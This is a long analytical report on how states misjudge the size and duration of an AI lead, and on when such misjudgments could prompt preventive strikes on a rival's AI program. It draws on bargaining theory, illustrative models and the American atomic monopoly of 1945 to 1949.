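# Misjudging the Size and Duration of an AI Lead

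## What an AI lead is and how it can be misjudged

A state that believes it is ahead of a rival in artificial intelligence (AI) may one day have to decide whether to disable the rival's program while it still can. Its leaders would base that decision on how far ahead they think they are and how long they expect to stay ahead. The size of the lead is hard to check because the rival has good reason to hide its progress. How long the lead will last is a forecast, so spying on the rival's current program can't settle it.

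An AI lead is the advantage that the most advanced AI developer, or its home state, has over the next most advanced one. The state that is ahead is the frontrunner, whether or not it knows it is ahead.

### Size and duration

The size of a lead is how much more the leader's AI can do than the rival's at a given moment. Its duration is how long the leader will stay ahead if nobody interferes. A large lead can end sooner than a small one, though it is easy to confuse size with duration. In a foot race, a runner 300 meters ahead of someone who runs one meter per second faster will lose the lead in five minutes, while a runner ten meters ahead of someone equally fast will keep it for the whole race.

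Duration here is the distance divided by the closing speed, which is the pursuer's speed minus the leader's. Suppose the runner with the 300-meter lead does five meters per second and the pursuer six, so the lead lasts five minutes. An observer who misjudges the distance by a tenth gets the remaining time wrong by a tenth, or thirty seconds. But if the observer underestimates the pursuer's speed by a tenth, at 5.4 meters per second, they expect the lead to last twelve and a half minutes. Because the closing speed is a small difference between two larger numbers, a modest error in either runner's speed causes a large error in the duration. The same should hold in AI whenever both sides are moving fast and at nearly the same pace. Duration is therefore harder to estimate reliably than distance, even if both sides keep a constant speed.

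Analysts often report a different measure, the lag in months between one side reaching a level of capability and the other side reaching it. In the race, it is the time between the two runners passing the same tree. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best proprietary models in early December. The lead will not necessarily end in 93 days, because a follower can stay 93 days behind for years.

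A lead can also change in size while the rival's lag in time stays the same. The research group Epoch AI merges many tests into a single index of capability, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. A rival whose lag in time stayed the same would have ended up almost twice as far behind in points.

A frontrunner can go wrong in four ways.

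| Error | What the frontrunner believes | One way to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating size | The rival is further behind than it really is | The rival keeps its best model unreleased |
| Underrating size | The rival is closer than it really is | The rival's models do well on published tests and badly at real work |
| Overrating duration | The lead will last longer than it really will | The rival copies faster than anyone expected |
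| Underrating duration | The lead will end sooner than it really will | Analysts take one burst of progress for a trend |

A state can overestimate the size of its lead while underestimating how long it will last. It might wrongly think, for example, that its rival is hopelessly behind today but about to leap ahead. A state that underestimates the size of its lead badly enough will think it is behind.

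Copying makes it harder to forecast how long a lead will last, because the follower's progress then depends partly on the leader's. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so advances by the leader also help the follower. The United States accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, according to ABC News' *China closes the technology gap with the US* (2026), an Associated Press report. The duration of a lead depends a good deal on how much of the follower's speed comes from copying, since a leader can try to cut off copying but can do much less about a rival's own talent.

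The rival makes estimates too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that two states could go to war, each expecting to win, and that one might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems.

### What a strike could mean

A strike is any forcible act meant to disable a rival's program, from cyber sabotage to military attack. The term doesn't cover restrictions on selling chips to a rival, though these may slow its program just as much.

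Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), lists as possible targets for an attack on an AI program the laboratories, chip factories, data centers and power supply, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. His list of means includes missiles, hacking, assassination, and sabotage so subtle that the victim may not notice it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the poisoning of training data on the internet. Mueller thinks the victim's response would depend heavily on how outrageous the act was and how easily the victim could trace it. A missile strike on a data center would leave little doubt about either, but a failed training run might be the result of sabotage or an ordinary bug.

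Researchers disagree about whether the quieter methods would work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that sabotage is so easy that the threat of it already restrains the leading AI powers. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, though they allow that a state might risk war to keep the other side from gaining a decisive advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation, and that even sabotage has mostly happened in wartime. A frontrunner may therefore find that any strike strong enough to work could start a war.

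A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to attack. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, while war that is merely preventive usually is not. Writers don't always keep to this distinction, though. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, uses "preemptive war" for an attack to keep another state from acquiring dangerous AI, which is preventive on these definitions.

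Much of the writing on the subject is about a trailing state that strikes because it fears the leader. Mueller observes that preventive attack could also appeal to a leading state that wanted to keep its lead. Either state may think it has a window, a period in which it is stronger relative to its rival than it expects to be later. A leading state acts preventively if it strikes to protect its lead, and pre-emptively if it strikes because it expects a rival attack on its data centers next week. In a crisis, its leaders might not be sure which they were doing.

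### Who makes the estimates

Intelligence agencies estimate rivals' progress for governments, and only they have spies and intercepted messages. Their most formal product in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agencies' joint judgment, in which an agency may record dissent. Old NIEs are valuable to historians because they show what the government believed and who disagreed.

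Government safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test models directly. Companies know their own models better than anyone, but they know their competitors' models mainly from the outside, and they have products to sell. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the company's own tests showed the model about level with the best from Anthropic and OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In this case, an outside tester, Artificial Analysis, got much the same result.

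Outside researchers provide some of the missing information, but most can test only what a company sells. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was able to learn much more in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic let it study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR how to combine it, so even a foreign intelligence service that stole all of it would have faced the same uncertainty.

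### Why an AI program is harder to count than missiles

Missiles are physical objects that can be counted, though American analysts have miscounted them. AI has no comparable object to count. Sarah Kreps writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the progress that matters is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. A developer can copy code, conceal it, or show only the part it wants others to see. Kreps considers ambiguity about rivals' progress a greater danger than the arrival of very advanced AI.

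The most visible part of an AI program is its compute, the chips and computing operations used to train and run AI. Few companies can make advanced chips, and large data centers draw a lot of electricity, so Brundage thinks that states can already form a fair idea of how much computing power others own. But he says even a perfect count would not be enough, because a country may run a data center on another country's soil, the same chips can serve many purposes and it is hard to tell from outside what they are doing, and a developer with better algorithms gets more from each chip.

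*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. The estimates were too high even though the outsiders who made them were very interested in the answer and were studying a company in an open society. If reaching the frontier takes less compute than outsiders assumed, a rival that is short of chips may also be closer to it than its chip count would suggest.

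Unreleased models also make a lead hard to judge. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence, whether or not it has been released, but outsiders can test only those that have been. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test. A state whose rival publishes open-weight models can measure how good those models are, but it still won't know how good the rival's unreleased models are.

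Companies have begun to publish a little about their internal work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see what happens inside these labs, and gives figures such as the share of the company's AI research done by AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released curves of their pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan says that labs rarely share such data, and that the measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A worried rival would presumably most want to know about those abilities.

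Even without all this secrecy, the size of a lead would have no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the problem with temperature, where one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. No scale of AI capability has that property, so a gap of five points may be trivial on one part of a test and enormous on another. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). That figure measures performance on tests, and nobody knows how it translates into economic or military strength. The test scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with a margin that runs from about 152 to 158, even though outsiders could test that model as much as they liked.

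With those cautions, American companies lead as of December 2026, followed by Chinese companies. The order just below the top changes quickly. ABC News reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. In October, its successor came within three points of the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index. Opinions differ more about what happens next than about the present. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese lag may grow to as much as nine months.

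### Why most of the evidence is nuclear

No state is known to have struck a rival's AI program to keep a lead, but states have faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons several times. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Mueller notes that almost every method a state might use against an AI program has already been used or considered against nuclear programs. Many of the archives are now open, so researchers can compare what leaders believed about a nuclear lead with what was true, which nobody can yet do for AI.

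The comparison with the atomic bomb is weaker than it looks, partly because governments built the bomb, whereas AI is mainly the work of companies. An American president in 1946 could ask how many bombs the country had, but a president today who asks how far ahead the country is in AI depends on what several competing firms choose to disclose. Ownership also affects what a lead is worth to the state. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use a powerful system built by a private American laboratory, in which case they would have less reason to fear it. The number of companies also affects what a strike could achieve. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. If Gul is right, a strike on the best Chinese developer might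 do little more than move the second best into first place. Mueller, however, describes the Chinese effort as the more centrally controlled of the two.

No one has shown that an AI lead will let a country disarm a nuclear-armed state, either. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that it probably never will, even if the leading country reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. In a nuclear first strike, a country tries to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles, and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender can add decoys and cut its command systems off from outside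 networks. Even perfect missile defense would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle a bomb in. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve the odds of a first strike succeeding, but he cannot see how it could produce an estimate of those odds that a national leader would have reason to trust.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the danger more seriously. They imagine AI that locates submarines throughout the oceans or pinpoints every mobile launcher. These are conjectures, and on present evidence Fearon has the stronger argument. But his argument concerns what a leader could reasonably believe, and leaders are not always reasonable. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

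This changes how the early nuclear cases apply to AI. In 1945 the United States led in the weapon itself, and the Soviet Union had no such weapon to retaliate with. A frontrunner in AI would lead in a technology it still had to turn into military power, and if its rival were China or the United States, it would be attacking a country that could destroy its cities. A frontrunner that understood that a strike had a less certain gain and risked far more damage in return should be less tempted to strike than the United States was in the 1940s.

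## When a mistaken belief about a lead makes a strike more likely

Even a successful strike does the attacker some harm, and if it leads to war, both sides suffer great harm. A frontrunner and its rival should therefore both prefer to settle in advance on roughly the terms that fighting would have produced. Explaining how a mistaken belief about a lead could cause a strike first requires explaining why states fail to reach such settlements.

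### Why states fight when a deal would cost both less

The standard answer comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which imagines two states that must divide $100. Each can instead fight for the whole sum, at a cost of $20 and with an even chance of winning, so war is worth $30 to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. The cost of fighting creates this room for a deal, so a costlier war leaves more room. Fearon concludes that a state's expected gain from a war does little to explain why the war happened. One must also explain what kept the two sides from a bargain that both would have preferred.

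One obstacle is private information, meaning facts that one side knows and hides. If each state in the example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Fearon illustrates this with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not correct Russia's estimate. The Russians would have dismissed a mere announcement as bluster, and a convincing explanation would have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

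A trailing AI power that had nearly caught up would be in Japan's position. Its strongest unreleased model would be the best proof of its progress, but the frontrunner might learn from a demonstration what to steal or sabotage. Without proof, the frontrunner would have little reason to believe the trailing power's claims. As Fearon shows, a state will announce whatever gets it the best terms, so an opponent who knows this learns nothing from the announcement.

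The other obstacle can lead to war even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose both sides agree that the frontrunner is ahead now and that the rival will catch up. The rival would promise moderation in return for being left alone, but no court or police force could hold it to that promise once it was strong. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In his account, the declining state goes to war because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" when its rival has grown stronger, even if it expects no later attack.

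Fearon gives an exact condition. Let a be the declining state's chance of losing a war now, b its chance of losing one later, and w its cost of fighting. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one. It attacks if

δb − a > w(1 − δ)²

For a patient state, one with δ close to 1, the right-hand side is close to zero. If δ is 0.9 and the losses from war equal what the whole prize yields in one period, a rise in the chance of defeat from 30% to 50% is more than enough to satisfy the inequality.

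That result makes preventive war look too attractive, because it treats the war's damage as temporary and its benefits as permanent. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) instead assumes that war permanently destroys a share f of whatever is in dispute. If s is the expected shift in the probability of winning, a very patient declining state fights when s(1 − f) > f. A war that would destroy a fifth of the prize is worth fighting only to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half the prize, the shift would have to exceed 100 points, which is impossible. Under Powell's condition, then, a frontrunner that expected nuclear retaliation to destroy half the prize would have no reason to attack a rising rival, however fast it was rising.

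Fearon points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid attack by giving up part of what would make it stronger. In AI, a rival might cap its purchases of chips or admit foreign inspectors to its data centers. But the frontrunner would still have to believe that the rival had no better algorithm hidden elsewhere. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to AI and describes the commitment problem as the more dangerous.

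A frontrunner might also strike to save money. Powell notes that a state may prefer war if holding off a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Staying ahead in AI means paying for one generation of models after another, and a government that expected to do so indefinitely might see a strike as cheaper.

### A small model of the frontrunner's choice

The model below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. It leaves out bargaining and shows only when a frontrunner that cannot get a reliable deal would choose to strike.

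Permanent dominance is worth 1 to the frontrunner, and parity with the rival is worth v, which is less than 1. If nobody interferes, the lead will last for a share d of the future, after which there will be parity. Waiting is therefore worth

d + (1 − d)v

A strike costs c and makes the lead permanent with probability p. If it fails, the future is the same as it would have been without a strike. Striking is therefore worth

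p + (1 − p)[d + (1 − d)v] − c

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves p(1 − d)(1 − v) − c, so the frontrunner strikes if

p(1 − d)(1 − v) > c

The left-hand side is the gain from striking. It multiplies the chance p that the strike works by the share of the future it would change and by how much better dominance is than parity. A government that thinks its rival is far behind will probably also think it can break into the rival's systems and shut the program down, so overrating the size of a lead raises the government's estimate of p and favors a strike. Beliefs about the lead's duration affect d, and overrating the duration favors waiting.

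The table sets v at 0.4 and c at 0.25.

| What the frontrunner believes | p | d | Gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth about a small, short lead | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.144 | Wait |
| Same lead, size overrated | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.336 | Strike |
| Same lead, size and duration overrated | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.126 | Wait |
| The truth about a large, longer lead | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.168 | Wait |
| Same lead, duration underrated | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.378 | Strike |

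With the small lead, a strike would be a mistake, since the frontrunner would give up 0.25 for something worth 0.144. A frontrunner that overestimates only the size of its lead makes this mistake. One that also overestimates the duration correctly waits, but only because its two errors offset each other. If its intelligence analysts correct only the error about duration, the government will attack when it would otherwise have waited.

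With the large lead, the frontrunner correctly judges that its rival is weak now, and its only mistake is expecting that weakness to end sooner than it will. It therefore attacks out of fear, even though it could have stayed ahead for most of the future. At p = 0.7, it strikes whenever it believes d is below about 0.4.

The two beliefs have varied separately so far, but in practice they may move together. A president who hears that "we are far ahead" may conclude both that a strike would work and that there is no hurry. Suppose that a single belief, x, sets both p and d and ranges from 0 to 1. The gain becomes x(1 − x)(1 − v), which is zero at either extreme and greatest at x = 0.5. With v still at 0.4, the gain peaks at 0.15, so at a cost of 0.25 the frontrunner never strikes. If the cost falls to 0.1, it strikes whenever x is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Below that range it thinks a strike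 is too likely to fail, and above it the lead looks safe enough without one.

Whether overconfidence or alarm is the dangerous mistake depends on the correct value of x. If x should be 0.1, a government that inflates it to 0.5 attacks when it should have waited. If x should be 0.9, the danger is a scare that lowers the government's estimate to 0.6 and leads it to attack. A worse scare that lowered the estimate to 0.1 would leave the government too pessimistic to attack.

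These results depend on some generous assumptions, the most generous being that a failed strike leaves things as they were, when it might start a war. If failure lowers the payoff by a further 0.2, then at d = 0.2 the frontrunner has to believe that p is above 0.66 before it strikes, up from 0.52. Overrating p also becomes more harmful, because a government that is sure of success hardly thinks about what happens if it fails.

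Permanent success is nearly as unlikely, since a rival can rebuild. If a successful strike secured only half of the time the frontrunner would otherwise have lost, every gain in the table would halve, and neither mistaken frontrunner would attack. Placing a lower value on parity, however, would make a strike more attractive. A government that believed parity would be as bad as having no worthwhile future would set v at 0, which would raise the gain in the first row to 0.24, just short of the cost. Fear of parity could therefore bring a frontrunner close to striking even if it judged both the size and the duration of its lead correctly.

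### The choice of the lagging side

The rival in this model does nothing, but a real rival makes a similar calculation. Suppose that permanent domination by the frontrunner would be a loss of 1 for the trailing state, which puts the chance of this at t. A strike would prevent domination with probability q, but would itself bring a loss of k. The trailing state attacks if qt > k. With q at 0.5 and k at 0.3, a trailing state that puts t at 0.4 waits, since qt is 0.2. If it overrates the frontrunner and puts t at 0.8, qt is 0.4 and it attacks.

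Overrating the leader can also discourage an attack, because the trailing state may assume that the leader's defenses are excellent too. If q falls to 0.3, the product drops to 0.24 and the trailing state holds back again. A strike is most likely when the trailing state believes the leader will soon be unbeatable but is still vulnerable today. American companies and officials who exaggerate their lead to investors or voters might encourage Beijing to believe that the United States will soon be unbeatable, without doing anything to dispel the belief that it is vulnerable now.

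A state may attack even earlier if it fears what its rival will choose to do. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models two states, each of which may acquire a powerful new weapon at an unpredictable time. War can break out before either has it, because a state may decide to fight at once if it expects the future to favor its rival and expects whoever gets the weapon first to fight to keep the monopoly. Bas and Coe think such wars should be rare, because governments seldom know what the next important technology will be, and most new technologies change the balance of power only slightly. The first reason doesn't apply to AGI, which governments have been hearing about for years. But nobody has a confident estimate of how AGI would change the balance of power, which a government would also need before deciding to fight.

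### Windows that states used and windows they did not

The mistakes in the table correspond to two causes of war that the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes in his book *Causes of War*: false optimism about the outcome of the fighting, and a window that is about to close. Van Evera stresses that an imagined window can cause a war just as a real one can, which must be true in any model where the attacker acts on its beliefs.

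A strike can happen without false optimism, though. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Fearon answers that a preventive war can begin because they agree, since both may see correctly which of them is rising. The frontrunner in the last row of the table also sees the present balance accurately.

The historical record is mixed on whether states attack when they have a window of opportunity. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest." *Windows of Opportunity*, a 1984 article by the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, found that states often let such windows close. The two findings are compatible because Taylor was describing only wars that happened, which leaves out every occasion when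 a state had a window and did not attack. Lebow's question of whether states use their windows is more useful for estimating how likely a frontrunner is to attack.

Political costs are one reason for restraint. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force led by Karl Mueller, cites Israel's decision not to attack Egypt first in October 1973 as a case where political costs outweighed considerable military advantages. According to the study, the appeal of attacking first depends on how certain the enemy's attack is and how much the attacker would gain by moving first. The strike condition leaves out the certainty of an enemy attack, because a frontrunner in AI might attack a rival that it never expected to attack anyone.

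Bas and Coe offer a case in which states did use the window. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading muskets to the Maori tribes of northern New Zealand. Tribes with muskets attacked tribes without them, in wars that lasted almost thirty years and, on some estimates, killed or displaced more than a quarter of the native population. Bas and Coe argue that the first attackers were trying to secure an advantage they knew would not last, since the traders would soon reach other harbors. In terms of the strike condition, p was high and d was low, and c was low because muskets let the attackers kill from a distance. The case fits the theory but doesn't test it well, because the tribes also had old rivalries to settle, and weapons that make conquest easy would have encouraged raiding even if the monopoly had looked permanent.

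Their model gives a condition for war that resembles the strike condition. Let λ be the chance in each period that the rival acquires the weapon, and δ the weight on the next period, as in Fearon's model. Rearranged, the condition is that the state with the monopoly fights if

λ × δ/(1 − δ) × (power it would lose − both sides' costs of war) > its chance of defeat + its own costs

The loss of power is multiplied by the chance that the rival catches up, so even a huge loss will not cause a war if it seems remote enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading state would win 90% of the time today and 50% once the rival caught up, that war would cost each side a tenth of the annual prize every year from then on, and that δ is 0.95 a year. The leading state then fights if it believes λ, the chance of the rival catching up, is above about 5% a year. A government that expected its monopoly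 to last thirty years would leave the rival alone, while one that expected ten years would attack, even if both placed the same value on the monopoly.

It is therefore hard to tell why a government did not strike when it had the chance. It may have held back because the losses from a strike would have been too great, or because it thought it had plenty of time. Bas and Coe make this point about the United States, whose failure to prepare for a preventive war before 1949 is consistent with either explanation.

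### Waiting for better evidence

The frontrunner in the small model chooses only once, but a real one could wait a few months and look again. That option matters a good deal when the frontrunner is unsure how long its lead will last, because it could learn more while it waits. Uncertainty about d doesn't change the gain from an immediate strike, which depends only on the average of d.

In the table's large-lead case, p is 0.7 and c is 0.25. Suppose the government thinks d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. The average gain from striking now is 0.273, which exceeds the cost by 0.023. If the government could learn which figure is right by waiting briefly, it could strike only in the bad case, where the gain exceeds the cost by 0.128. That case has a probability of one half, so the expected net gain from waiting is 0.064, before subtracting any loss from the delay. Waiting is better as long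 as that loss is less than 0.041.

Underestimating how long a lead will last therefore does harm in two ways. It makes a strike seem more worthwhile, and it makes waiting for the evidence that would correct the mistake seem riskier. A government that thinks its rival will draw level next month may feel it has no time for another round of intelligence gathering, which it could do if it thought it had ten years.

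Bas and Coe analyze this kind of waiting in a second version of their model, where the rival's chance of success grows with time. Early on, the rival is unlikely to succeed in the next period, so the leading state puts off war. It attacks, if at all, when the rival seems close to success. The rival may succeed before then, sooner than anyone expected, so some powerful states tolerate a rival's breakthrough only because it surprised them.

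A trailing state therefore benefits from hiding its progress, even when everyone knows it has a program. If the leader could follow that progress, it would know when success was close and could time its attack. Otherwise, it has to consider success possible in any of many years, and no single year looks urgent. The trailing state cannot reassure the leader just by saying that its progress is slow, because it would say so whether or not it was true. Inspections could make the claim believable, but only a state whose progress really was slow would want them. A Chinese laboratory that published its best model immediately would lose some of the protection that secrecy gives. Keeping the model back would help it as long as the Americans overestimated how long it would take to succeed.

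They may also guess early. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another's nuclear program imperfectly over time and holds off attacking until a weapon seems near. What happens then depends partly on chance, both in how the program progresses and in what the watching state discovers. Even with rational leaders, the model produces surprise breakthroughs and crises over suspected progress, and it may produce "mistaken" preventive wars. A state with a poor view of its rival can put off an attack for years and then launch one because of a misleading report.

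Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, trace such strikes to a rival's decision to invest in its military. If a state could see its rival's investments, it could deter a large one by threatening war, and there would be peace. When investments can escape detection, the rival may be tempted to build a weapon secretly and reveal it only when it is finished. The first state, aware of this risk, may attack without conclusive proof that a program exists, as in the 2003 Iraq war, the main case for the theory. AI falls between the two situations because large data centers are easier to detect than better algorithms.

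*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of preventive war predict too many wars because they assume that states know how power will shift. In practice, states have to estimate the shift from past and present strength, and a government that takes proper account of its own uncertainty has less reason to attack. This is compatible with Debs and Monteiro's argument if we distinguish two kinds of doubt. A frontrunner that doesn't know when a visible rival will catch up has a reason to wait and watch, but one that suspects a secret program that could be finished tomorrow may think that watching is useless.

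Robert Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that justified certainty about an opponent makes leaders less likely to go to war, but that being more certain than their information allows can make them more likely to. Schub says this false certainty is most common when leaders have no combat experience or when the officials who conduct diplomacy have no part in the estimate. In the numerical example above, a government that settled on d = 0.1 when the evidence equally supported 0.6 would see no reason to wait. A frontrunner that left its AI estimates to a few technical advisers might make the same mistake, although Schub's evidence concerns conventional military power.

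Accurate knowledge can also make war more likely. Powell points to Britain in the late 1930s, whose government was unsure for years how much Hitler wanted. As it learned more, it became convinced that nothing it was willing to concede would satisfy him, and war grew more likely. A frontrunner might similarly discover that its rival was as close, or as hostile, as the pessimists had said.

The frontrunner could also use the time to find out what its rival wants. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that adopts limited containment instead of war. Because containment leaves the rising state with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, friendly behavior becomes better evidence of friendly aims. The declining state then has a reason not to start a preventive war, even if it expects to lose a lot of power. In AI, limited containment might mean restricting chip sales while watching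 how the rival uses the systems it has. The argument is weaker if a breakthrough could come so quickly that the rival's behavior before it would be poor evidence of how the rival would behave afterwards.

### Whether it is safer to know a rival's position

Another group of models deals directly with whether competitors in a technology race are safer if they know how far along the others are. The danger in these models is an accident, because competitors skimp on safety to win. The competitors can't attack each other, so the models don't show whether better information would prevent a strike.

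*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of an AI race. In it, the danger grows as teams know more about one another's capabilities. Teams that discover they are close in capability have a strong reason to skimp on safety, since a small improvement in performance may decide the race.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, object that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume the highest performer always wins, even though real research involves luck. In their own model, each of two states has a random level of capability and chooses how much to spend on safety, which lowers its performance by the same amount. The better performer is more likely to win, but not certain to, and its chance of winning rises with what they call the decisiveness of the race.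 A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and about 98% of the time when it is 20. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the greater the chance of a disaster that harms both states.

In this model, making both states' capabilities public has two opposite effects, compared with races in which each state knows only its own. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less fiercely and can put more effort into safety, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. In most races the first effect is larger, so public knowledge reduces the risk. The second is larger in highly decisive races, where the better performer almost always wins. This agrees with the earlier model, in which the best performer always wins.

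Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related model by Eoghan Stafford and others in which a wider gap between competitors increases the danger if they are bitter enemies and reduces it if they are not. Underrating one's own lead can have the same effect as a close race. The United States pressed on with the atomic bomb during the Second World War, despite some physicists' fears about its safety, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

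In the safety models, two states that know they are level may take the greatest risks with their own technology. In the strike model with a single belief x, a frontrunner that knows it is barely ahead doesn't attack, because it expects the attack to fail. In a close race, publishing accurate measurements of both sides' AI could therefore make a strike less likely but an accident more likely.

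## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested its first, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. American officials knew throughout that they were ahead, but they were wrong about how long the lead would last. The intelligence agencies came to expect a monopoly about twice as long as the real one.

### Twenty years or three

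In *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Secretary of War Henry Stimson told the new president, Harry Truman, that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that the United States could not expect to hold it indefinitely. His advisers' estimates of how long the lead would last ranged from four to twenty years, according to a 1945 memorandum in the State Department files.

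The longest forecast came from General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the bomb. At the end of the war he told Congress that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build its own. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) traces this figure to Groves's low opinion of Soviet industry. In June 1945 Groves attended a meeting where executives of the companies behind the American plants estimated how long Soviet engineers would need to copy them. The president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, said at least four or five years, if they already had the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide said ten years for a plant that separated uranium as a gas. These estimates covered only the plants, but none was close to twenty years, and DuPont's was the more relevant because the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. Groves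 nevertheless left the meeting more confident that the Soviet Union would need over a decade.

Many of the scientists expected a much shorter monopoly. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists under James Franck told Stimson in June 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three or four years at most. Three hundred scientists at Los Alamos made a similar forecast that September. They argued that the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, that a bomb would work. Many American physicists had also studied with Soviet physicists before the war and knew how good they were.

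Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime research, agreed with the scientists. They had warned Stimson in September 1944 that the United States could not keep its secret for long, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They wanted countries to exchange information freely under international control, whereas Groves expected the bomb to give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage, according to the Energy Department history published by OSTI. Each side's forecast suited the policy it preferred. Houghton thinks the scientists lost influence in Washington partly because they had campaigned for international control.

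### The official dates

The Office of Reports and Estimates, which became the analytical branch of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was responsible for the government's forecast of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the office expected in October 1946 that this would happen between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. It repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

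| Forecast | Expected date | Error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Franck committee, June 1945 | mid-1948 to mid-1949 | 0.2 to 1.2 too early |
| Groves, 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | about 11 to 16 too late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee, July 1948 | January 1951 | 1.3 too late |
| CIA, July 1948 to August 1949, earliest date | mid-1950 | 0.8 too late |
| CIA, July 1948 to August 1949, most probable date | mid-1953 | 3.8 too late |

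The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the agency had misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic test by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950. The chairman then read out the agency's other date, mid-1953 (Burr 2009). The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), written the same month, also compares the test only with mid-1950. This was a poor defense, because mid-1950 was the earliest date the analysts had thought possible, and the test fell outside their range.

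Their error also grew relative to the time remaining. In July 1948 they estimated that the monopoly would last about five more years, but it lasted only fourteen more months. A year later they estimated four more years, when only two months remained.

### Ore, spies and old assumptions

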